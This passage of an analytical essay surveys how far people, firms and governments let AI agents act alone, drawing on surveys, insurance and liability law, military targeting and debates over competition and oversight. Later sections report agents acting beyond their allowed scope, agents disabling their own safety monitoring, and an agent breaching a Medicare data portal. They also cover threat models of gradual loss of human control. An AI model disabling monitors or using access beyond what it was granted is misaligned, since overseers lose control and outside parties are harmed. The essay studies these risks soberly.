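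Stripe's figure does not cover every agent. Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* in October that about 200 agents paid through Link, but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet use Link for agent purchases. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said that the technology was three months old and that people who tried it seemed to be coming back. The weekend shows a slow start rather than a settled refusal, because early figures for a successful product can be just as small.

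### Distrust, poor performance or lack of need

Distrust is the obvious explanation for these numbers, and surveys seem to support it. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

But if the 23% figure holds for the United States, about 60 million adults there would say they would trust an agent with a purchase. If they had placed all the orders that Stripe recorded, they would have spent about 33 cents each. Stripe handles only part of online shopping, but even fifty times as much would be less than $17 each. Most of them are evidently not using an agent to shop. As with Waymo's robotaxis, distrust among everyone else is not yet what limits growth, so there must be another reason why more people don't use these agents.

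Poor performance is part of the answer. Visa asked 22 personal agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended with a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. Many agents failed to ask basic questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Suppose an agent that succeeds with probability *p* saves its user *s* minutes, and that putting a wrong purchase right takes *r* minutes. Using it saves time on average only if

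*ps > (1 − p)r*

An agent that succeeds 57% of the time, and saves 20 minutes when it does, is worth using only if a mistake takes less than about 27 minutes to fix. Returning a television could easily take longer. If the buyer approved the purchase first, that would prevent most wrong orders, but a buyer who has to check whether the television is the right one has already done much of the shopping.

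Some people also don't want to hand off the task. "AI agents can solve shopping, but it's not really a problem to be solved," the marketing director Bryan MacDonald told the New York Times, as quoted by Landymore. Browsing can be enjoyable, and reordering the same groceries takes a few taps. This is the motivation factor from the research on delegation, and it applies less to chores such as disputing a bill by phone.

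Sellers also limit agent use. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents from its site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so even customers who fully trust an agent can't send it there. Amazon has reason to prefer its own assistant, which brought in $12 billion of additional sales in a year, or 2% of the company's business, by an estimate that Wahba attributes to the consulting firm Kearney.

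ChatGPT Agent lost at least three-quarters of its peak number of users within months. This suggests that poor performance and lack of need mattered more than distrust, since people who were afraid of it would mostly not have tried it. Some users may still have lost confidence after seeing it make mistakes.

OpenAI's work agents are the most useful comparison because they came from the same company. The Next Web (2026) reports that Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, which operates across a person's apps and files, together had about 10 million weekly users in July 2026. Codex alone had passed five million at the end of May. The 10 million figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and it counts people who opened the products, not the tasks they handed over. Even so, OpenAI's general agent for consumers lost most of its users while its work agents gained millions. A programmer can save hours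 with an agent and test the result, whereas a shopper may save only minutes and not notice a mistake until the order arrives.

Distrust still affects how people use an agent once they have one. Muse buyers approve each payment, OpenAI's wallet has spending limits, and even among the most experienced Claude Code users, more than half of sessions ran without full auto-approval. Distrust seems to explain the terms on which people delegate better than it explains how many people delegate.

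### Handing over judgement in a chat

A person can follow an AI's decisions without giving it any authority to act, for example by asking a chatbot what to write to a partner and then sending the answer word for word. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Claude followed this pattern, again using Claude to classify them. The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

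They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Neither losing a skill nor taking advice counts by itself. A patient who follows a doctor's orders, for example, may be acting entirely in line with their own values.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

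- Reality distortion: the AI confirms or encourages false beliefs. In severe cases it endorses a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to the AI. In severe cases they do so systematically, and may say that they trust only its ethical guidance.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. In severe cases this covers many decisions in several areas of life.

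Severe cases were rare. The most common, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations. At the rate for reality distortion, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for it.

Rates were much higher when the subject was personal. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up around 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and received exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Some people who had sent messages drafted by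 the AI later expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

Signs of actual harm were even rarer. About 0.018% of conversations showed that a user had acted against their values, and 0.048% that a user had adopted a distorted belief and, for example, acted on it. Both figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

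Claude's ratings were approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" rating could count as agreement with a "severe" one. The sample also came from one company's chatbot during a single week before Christmas. The rates are best taken as rough orders of magnitude, but the contrast between personal and technical subjects is large enough to hold even with considerable error.

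Users appeared to like these conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than the average rated conversation. Their share of rated conversations also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users rate a reply before they learn how the message was received or whether the advice was good, so high ratings may partly reflect relief at having the matter settled. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may have a lasting desire to defer. If they do, training a chatbot on such ratings could make it more willing to decide for people, even though nobody had given it permission to act.

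## What companies and governments let agents decide

A person who lets an agent send email mostly risks their own time and reputation. A company or government can give an agent authority over thousands of customers or citizens, but it also has to answer to insurers, auditors, regulators and courts. Surveys from 2026 leave very different impressions of how much authority organisations have given agents, mainly because they measured different things.

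### Using agents and letting them act alone

The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies every year whether they are "scaling" AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said yes, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures measure adoption and don't show how much authority companies give the agents.

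In an August 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they either let agents make some changes to live software with automated tests but no human review, or were working towards this within a year. The July figure was 75% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

The August survey supports several other figures. Only 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. As 84% of all respondents had such agents, the share of the whole sample that allowed it was

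*0.84 × 0.32 ≈ 0.27*

A headline writer could therefore choose 56%, 32% or 27%, depending on whether to count plans and organisations without agents.

The fall from July to August is weaker evidence than it looks. About 118 of the 140 August respondents had autonomous agents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and these respondents were self-selected readers and panel members. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59] in the same month, and it is unlikely that so many companies changed tools that quickly. This suggests that the two surveys reached different kinds of company. Plumb points out that the fall also appeared among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%. But an earlier VentureBeat survey, described by Machine Learning Times, put the overall share at about two-thirds, so July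 may have been unusually high.

PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports much less delegation, based on a May survey of 60 technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. All the wholesalers, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms limited agents to looking up information. No company fully allowed autonomous action. Only 5% of retailers let agents carry out actions, and then only with human approval. If each industry supplied 20 of the 60 executives, that 5% was one retailer.

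These firms make, move or sell physical goods. Technology companies are more permissive. In an earlier survey by the same publisher, PYMNTS (2026) found that nearly 40% of product leaders were open to some autonomous access by November 2025, as were more than half of those in the technology sector. The McKinsey and PYMNTS results are compatible, because a company can scale its use of agents without letting them do anything alone. A wholesaler, for example, could use agents in every department just to look up prices.

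The accounting and consulting firm EY asked the same 1,754 senior leaders in business and government about several kinds of authority, which makes the answers easier to compare. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that agents did lower-risk internal work at 83% of organisations and dealt with customers at 60%. They could make or approve material business decisions at 41%, initiate financial transactions at 21%, and sign and execute contracts at 19%. Someone may still have to approve the payments that agents initiate, so at most 21% of these organisations let agents pay unsupervised.

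In an IBM survey of 1,667 executives responsible for AI, 48% said their agents could start and complete tasks that span several workflows, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). The table lists the main results roughly from least to most authority.

| Sponsor | Who answered | What the question counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
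| IBM, with Oxford Economics | 1,667 executives responsible for AI | Agents that start and finish tasks across workflows | 48% |
| VentureBeat | 140 self-selected readers and panel members | Some changes to live software without human review | 32% of those with autonomous agents |
| EY, with Oxford Economics | 1,754 business and government leaders | Agents that make or approve material decisions | 41% |
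| EY, with Oxford Economics | The same leaders | Agents that sign and execute contracts | 19% |
| PYMNTS | 60 technology executives at large US goods firms | Autonomous action fully allowed | None |

Surveys with broader questions report higher numbers. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne. More than half said their AI could act without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. But the survey included predictive analytics and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed steps). Companies ran both unattended long before language models, so the result is poor evidence about agents.

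*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports another survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, though that figure could include companies that had removed only one minor approval. Only about three in ten would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation without anyone checking its work.

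The highest figure comes from Caylent, which sells cloud engineering services. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems if the right safeguards were in place. Almost anyone can agree to that, since each respondent can decide which safeguards are right.

Most of these sponsors sell AI, advice about AI or tools for controlling it, so they benefit if readers conclude that companies are adopting agents quickly and need help. But in all their surveys, respondents reported less delegation when a question named a costly action, such as signing a contract, than when it asked about AI in general.

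### Liability

In IBM's survey, 75% of executives said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. A delay is a weaker limit than a refusal, and the survey answer does not show which obstacle caused the delay. Liability is an obstacle in almost every industry.

Companies can be held responsible for a chatbot's mistakes even when they blame the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800 after its chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small, but an agent with authority to offer refunds could make the same mistake with every customer.

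Responsibility is harder to assign when agents act on both sides of a transaction. If a shopping agent buys the wrong plane ticket and the law makes the airline refund it, the airline has reason to block agents or demand proof that a person approved the purchase. If the customer must pay, the customer has reason not to use an agent. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology's account of a workshop with lawyers, technologists and former officials, makes this argument. A court ruling could therefore make one party less cautious and the other more so. Clear rules should still help, because a company can budget for a risk more easily once it knows it is liable.

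The workshop's participants also worried that it would be hard to trace agents' actions to whoever was responsible. Most computer logs are designed for accounts used by people. If a customer's agent asks a retailer's agent for help, that agent calls a third company's software, and something goes wrong, the logs may not show who caused the mistake.

### Insurance

Businesses normally insure against liability, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI-related losses by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard US policy wording released an optional exclusion for general liability policies. The exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

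By April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to adopt the standard exclusions or their own versions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. These are records of wording that insurers filed, so they don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

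Insurers have good reason to worry about many customers making the same mistake at once. If *n* customers each have a probability *p* of losing an amount *L* in a year, the insurer's expected loss is

*npL*

If an insurer covers 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of an AI failure that loses $100,000, its expected loss is $10 million. If the failures are independent, the total will usually fall between $8 million and $12 million, which the insurer can easily price. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the expected loss is still $10 million, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, which could bankrupt the insurer.

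These exclusions may discourage companies from using AI, but they give little reason to supervise it more closely. They apply to losses arising from generative AI, so a company could lose its cover whether it approves every output or none. General liability policies also mostly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. An agent that pays the wrong supplier causes a financial loss, which a business would usually have to insure under another policy.

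*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes insurers as divided over AI cover, with no clear standard. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Lyons compares the change to cyber insurance two decades ago, when insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies and then built a profitable market in separate cover. If insurers also sell separate cover for AI, they could charge lower premiums to companies that limit their agents.

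### Audit, sector rules and the EU AI Act

An organisation may also have to show afterwards what an agent did and why. Zorz found that 84% of security leaders said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49% could audit every action an agent took. A bank that cannot reconstruct how an agent made a payment decision will struggle to defend that decision to a regulator, even if it was correct.

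Financial regulators go further and expect a named person to answer for the outcome. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio whom Zorz quotes, gives Britain's senior managers regime and the Australian financial regulator APRA as examples. A manager whose career depends on an agent's decisions has a strong reason to restrict it. IBM's survey suggests that many companies have not settled who decides what, since 73% had identified decisions that need human oversight but only 61% said they defined AI decision rights clearly and applied them consistently.

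The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand the output, override it and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

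These duties allow a lot of delegation. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every decision, and most agents that write software or order office supplies fall outside the high-risk category. A separate EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. A lender could respond to both laws by employing someone to approve every loan without reviewing it. This would defeat the purpose of both laws, and a regulator would have to examine how the person worked to detect it. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them, until December 2027 for many uses.

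### Security

Agents can cause security problems without an outside attacker. About a quarter of the organisations in the survey of 1,100 reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval. Similar shares reported that an agent had seen data it should not have, or had started an action nobody had approved. A separate survey by the research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026).

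The obvious remedy is to write a short list of the systems an agent may use and the actions it may take, and have other software enforce it. Yet when respondents named their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do, the lowest share for any option. Nandakumara thinks this is because the list is hard to write for a new agent and nobody wants to interrupt useful work, so companies postpone writing it until they understand the agent better and then rarely return to it.

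The difficulty of setting up agents usually slows delegation, but it can also lead organizations to give an agent more authority. A busy IT department may find it easier to give an agent an employee's full access than to work out which folders it needs. In the same survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Only 65% of EY's respondents could immediately stop an agent or revoke its access.

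### The cost of reorganising work

Many companies add agents to work they designed for people. HFS Research found that 37% were placing agents on top of existing workflows and 32% were making limited improvements, while only one in five were redesigning workflows for autonomy. For example, an insurance claim that used to pass through four employees may still wait for all four, even if an agent prepares each step in seconds.

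Redesign has a large fixed cost, which favours big organisations. If an agent saves *s* dollars per case, a company handles *N* cases a year, and setting up and supervising the agent costs *F* dollars a year, the agent pays for itself only when

*sN > F*

At $5 saved per invoice and $500,000 a year in costs, a company would need to process more than 100,000 invoices a year to come out ahead. This could help explain why McKinsey found growth among large organisations and none among smaller ones. Caution alone would not explain that pattern, because large companies have bigger legal departments and more to lose from a scandal. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents also said that operating costs, including the price of running the models, had limited their use of AI.

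### AI developers

The companies that build AI models have given them more of their own work than almost any other organisation has. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

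The 90% figure measures who wrote the code contributions, not who decided what to build or whether to release it. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, but the growing volume of code makes close review difficult. Suppose an engineer added 100 lines a day in 2024. At 45 times that rate, the engineer would now be responsible for 4,500 lines a day, which would take nine hours to read at 500 lines an hour. Automated tests, or other copies of Claude, must do at least part of the checking.

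In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which makes it much less reliable than a count of code. A model might exaggerate its own role, although in Anthropic's earlier study of tool calls, Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. The large increase is more convincing than the exact percentage, if the company rated both months the same way.

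AI developers face few of the obstacles that slow a bank or a hospital in giving agents authority. They can change how they write code without customers' consent, they can test much of the result, and they employ people who know the models' weaknesses. They also have an unusually strong incentive, because faster research improves the product they sell. Their experience shows how much authority an organisation may grant under favourable conditions, but it is a poor forecast for other industries. It still matters for AI risk, because some threat models begin with an AI developer deploying its own models internally.

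### Maven and the war with Iran

Governments have delegated part of the work of choosing military targets to AI. The US military's Maven system, supplied by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to identify possible targets and help officers plan strikes. It does not fire weapons itself.

Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

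Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

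Amodei's statement and the officials' criticism can both be true if the officers' control was only nominal. The pace of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show whether it was, because several people can review targets at once. With seven reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could get ten minutes.

The information available to those reviewers matters at least as much as their time. If an old database listed the school as a military building, an officer who checked the target against the same database would have approved it whether the check took ten seconds or ten minutes. A second check helps only if it can catch something the first one missed, for example by using a recent photograph. To judge who had effective control, investigators would need to know what the officers saw, how long they spent on each target and how many proposals they rejected.

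### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption. Diella had begun in January as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents.

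Diella has much less legal authority than the title of minister suggests. The presidential decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human politician kept the formal power. Rama also said decisions about tenders would move to Diella step by step, so the announcement was more a plan than a transfer of authority. Reuters noted in *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025) that the government had not explained what human oversight Diella would have.

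Even if Diella did choose the winning bids, people would still write the tender requirements, supply the data and maintain the software. An official who wanted to favour a company could write requirements that only that company could meet. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that developed Diella was put under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging at the agency.

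### Whether accidents change permissions

Organisations have often seen agents go wrong. In EY's survey, 99% reported at least one problem or near miss in the previous year in which someone had to intervene or repair the result, although EY did not ask how serious these were. Many of these organisations let agents make material decisions. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of organisations that test agents before release had seen an agent or other AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers.

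These surveys cannot show whether accidents make companies more cautious, because a company that gives agents more work will have more accidents even if it tightens its rules after each one. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after an accident. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% in VentureBeat's July survey to 42% in its August survey, which may reflect growing caution. But the two surveys had different respondents, and neither established why the share rose.

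OpenAI's disclosures came slightly too late to explain that increase. In September, the company published reports of six incidents, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical", and it did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

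By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). The company paused training and said its review would take months (Constantin, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, 2026). This response was substantial, but it came after the agents had acted.

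Later cases showed that an agent can exceed its authority even when no one has decided to give it more. In October, OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

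The best-documented response followed a breach in Australia on 19 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent doing research inside the company got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates of the response. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency did not notice the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

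Nobody in the Australian government had given the agent authority over the portal, so a policy against delegating to AI would not have protected Medicare. An agent's authority inside OpenAI created a risk for people who had no part in granting it.

The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report security incidents quickly. One recommendation is to consider a new crime for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. These measures would press AI developers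 to control their agents, but would not directly stop an Australian insurer from letting an agent settle claims.

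## Whether usefulness and competition will outweigh caution

In EY's 2026 survey, 83% of organisations let AI agents do lower-risk internal work, but only 19% let them sign contracts. That boundary could move as agents become cheaper and more reliable. Some writers argue that agents are so useful, and competition so strong, that people will hand over broad authority even if they feel uneasy. Others argue that people will hold authority back until agents have earned it, because badly controlled agents lose money. Older industries faced similar pressures, so their history helps to test both arguments.

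### The argument for delegation

The argument that people will hand over authority has four premises:

- People want results, and advice is only a way of getting them.
- As agents speed up, waiting for human approval takes a growing share of the time.
- An organisation that stops waiting gains on its rivals.
- Rivals then have to do the same or lose ground, whatever they think of the risk.

The debate began with a proposal to avoid agents altogether. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Karnofsky called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would do the same calculation and then carry out the best option itself.

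The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would lose to agents. Drivers want directions only as a way to arrive. An investor can do little with a tip that goes out of date within microseconds, but would gladly own a program that trades on it. Gwern added that an agent can match any tool, because it can always just give advice.

Gwern also predicted that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose what to study and how long to work on a problem. The prediction was about half right. Language models learned most of what they know by predicting existing text, which involves no action in the world. Developers then made them much better at programming and mathematics by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success.

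Companies now sell agents to millions of people, so Gwern was right that customers would want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that developers make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

But customers who want a result may also want a say in it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on alternatives to general-purpose agents, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that oversight exists to get people what they want, so it is part of the work rather than an obstacle to it. A couple who hire an architect want to choose between floor plans, so an architect who built the house without asking them would have done a worse job. The premise that people only want results holds best for chores, where they don't care how the job gets done.

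### Planning ability and permission to act

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a more cautious version of the argument for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether companies will have strong incentives to build AI that makes and carries out plans and understands how it could gain power over people. He gives three reasons to expect this:

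- Planning is useful. Running a business or a scientific experiment means choosing actions by their likely consequences, often with little room for trial and error.
- It may be the cheapest method. Developers might find it easier to train one general planner and adapt it to many jobs than to automate each job separately.
- It may appear uninvited. A system trained for another purpose could develop planning because planning helps, and its developers might not notice.

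Carlsmith counts all three as incentives. If customers want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness but also lists reasons to doubt it. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require a planner. People have often claimed that AI would need a certain ability for a task because humans use it, and Carlsmith thinks these claims have a poor record. A group of simpler systems might also do a planner's job. For example, four systems could together replace a chief executive. One would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide the chosen plan into tasks.

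A company could also give one of those roles to a person, which Carlsmith sees as a possible check on the system. But he expects pressure to automate the role as the person becomes the slowest part of the process. He also notes that if the person's work doesn't constrain what the system does, it may not matter whether a human or a machine does it.

Carlsmith's three reasons support the claim that companies will build AI that can plan. They are weaker evidence that people will let it act alone, because he also counts a system that plans but only answers questions as an agent. For example, an AI would need very little authority to plan a week of legal research, decide which cases to read and hand a lawyer a memo, even though the work takes a lot of planning.

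### The approver as a bottleneck

To show how approval slows an agent down, Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, and the agent's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

*1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)*

This factor cannot exceed *1/h*. A trading firm whose staff cause half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, however fast its software becomes. If an insurance claim takes an agent 50 minutes and a human reviewer 10, making the agent ten times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 15, and the reviewer then accounts for two-thirds of the time.

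Gwern thinks this explains why nobody stopped Knight Capital's faulty trading program sooner. A high-speed trading firm with enough people in the process to catch such a fault would have been too slow to make money.

Keeping a person involved can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first the person chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

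Chess is a favourable case for this argument because its rules are complete and every game shows who played better. A manager who overrules an agent about a lease may know something that nobody wrote down, and it could take years to find out who was right. Speed also matters less in most work than in trading. A ten-minute delay that would ruin a high-speed trader makes no difference to a ten-year lease.

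Even the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known sceptics of rapid AI change, accept that human approval is a bottleneck. In "AI as Normal Technology", written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that if a person must approve every action an AI system takes, in most cases either that person will approve actions without properly checking them or the system will lose out to a less safe competitor.

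However, Narayanan and Kapoor describe approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight and list many alternatives. An organisation can audit an agent's past work, monitor it for unusual behaviour, limit it to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, or have it stop automatically when losses pass a set amount. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. A supervisor who checks a sample of yesterday's claims does not slow down today's, so Amdahl's law does not count against that kind of control.

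Both sides therefore expect agents to do a great deal without step-by-step approval. They disagree about how many kinds of action this will cover, how serious the consequences of those actions will be, and whether people will still be able to stop the agent or take away its authority.

### Whether rivals who delegate pull ahead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI data company founder Alexandr Wang describe how competition could lead people to lose control of AI without anyone choosing to give it up, because each step saves time or money and seems sensible by itself. In their scenario, companies start by using AI for emails and administration, then let it run projects, departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, other companies need it to keep up. Eventually, employees lose the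 skills to take over again, and turning the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no example of a company that failed because it kept its human managers, so they describe a possible mechanism rather than an observed trend. Some early steps of that mechanism are visible, though, since many companies have deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

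The account also depends on delegation bringing quick gains, which earlier technologies often didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David on electric power. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the gains barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners saw large benefits only after they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how people worked. A cautious owner could wait, watch others make mistakes and still catch up. Many companies are now adding agents to workflows designed for people, so their rivals may have similar time to wait.

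AI developers may have less time, because agents already do much of their work. Competitive pressure to delegate is therefore likely to be strongest inside the companies that build AI, some of which also worry most about losing control of it.

### Drexler's alternative

Drexler accepts that competition will put AI in charge of decisions that must be made fast, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. He thinks strategy is different, because speed matters less, the stakes are higher and people may not agree on the goal. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person who chooses among them loses little. In an emergency, a leader could pick quickly from a short list or use a response approved in advance. The United States, for example, has spent decades revising its nuclear strategy, although any retaliation would have to be swift. Drexler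 therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

He also doubts that anyone needs one agent with broad abilities. Customers pay for services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service requires every skill. Developers could build a separate system for each service and have competing systems check one another's work. A single general agent would be more dangerous without being much more useful.

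One language model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions, although Drexler expected separate systems to provide many such skills. His case for narrow roles can still survive, because companies can give a general model a narrow job, such as matching invoices to orders, and many do. But a general agent's role is easier to widen. A company that wanted more from a specialised invoice program would have to buy or build another product, whereas it can expand a general agent's job by changing its permissions.

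A leader who chooses from a menu of options may also have less control than Drexler suggests. If the leader can't judge the options, they have only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide. Drexler replies that developers can build advisers without rewarding them for having their advice accepted, but he admits that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". Both Drexler and Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore be right, because executives might keep formal authority for decades while AI systems determine most of their decisions.

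Drexler gives one reason why real supervision could take less human time per agent. Human employees each have to learn from their own experience, but agents that run on the same software can share it. Suppose that AI agents handling shipping encounter 500 kinds of unusual situation, and that a person needs six minutes to explain how to handle each one. Explaining them all would take 50 hours, or 18 seconds per agent if 10,000 agents share the explanations. This works only if the agents recognise an unusual situation and ask for help, and a wrong explanation would spread to all 10,000.

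Drexler acknowledges that people could use narrow services to cause harm or to build dangerous general agents. Because so many people want to build such agents, he thinks someone probably will unless others actively prevent it.

### The argument for restraint

The opposing argument also has four premises:

- Poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.
- Organisations therefore try a system on small matters before they trust it with large ones.
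- A system that would cause serious harm will usually reveal the problem in those small matters.
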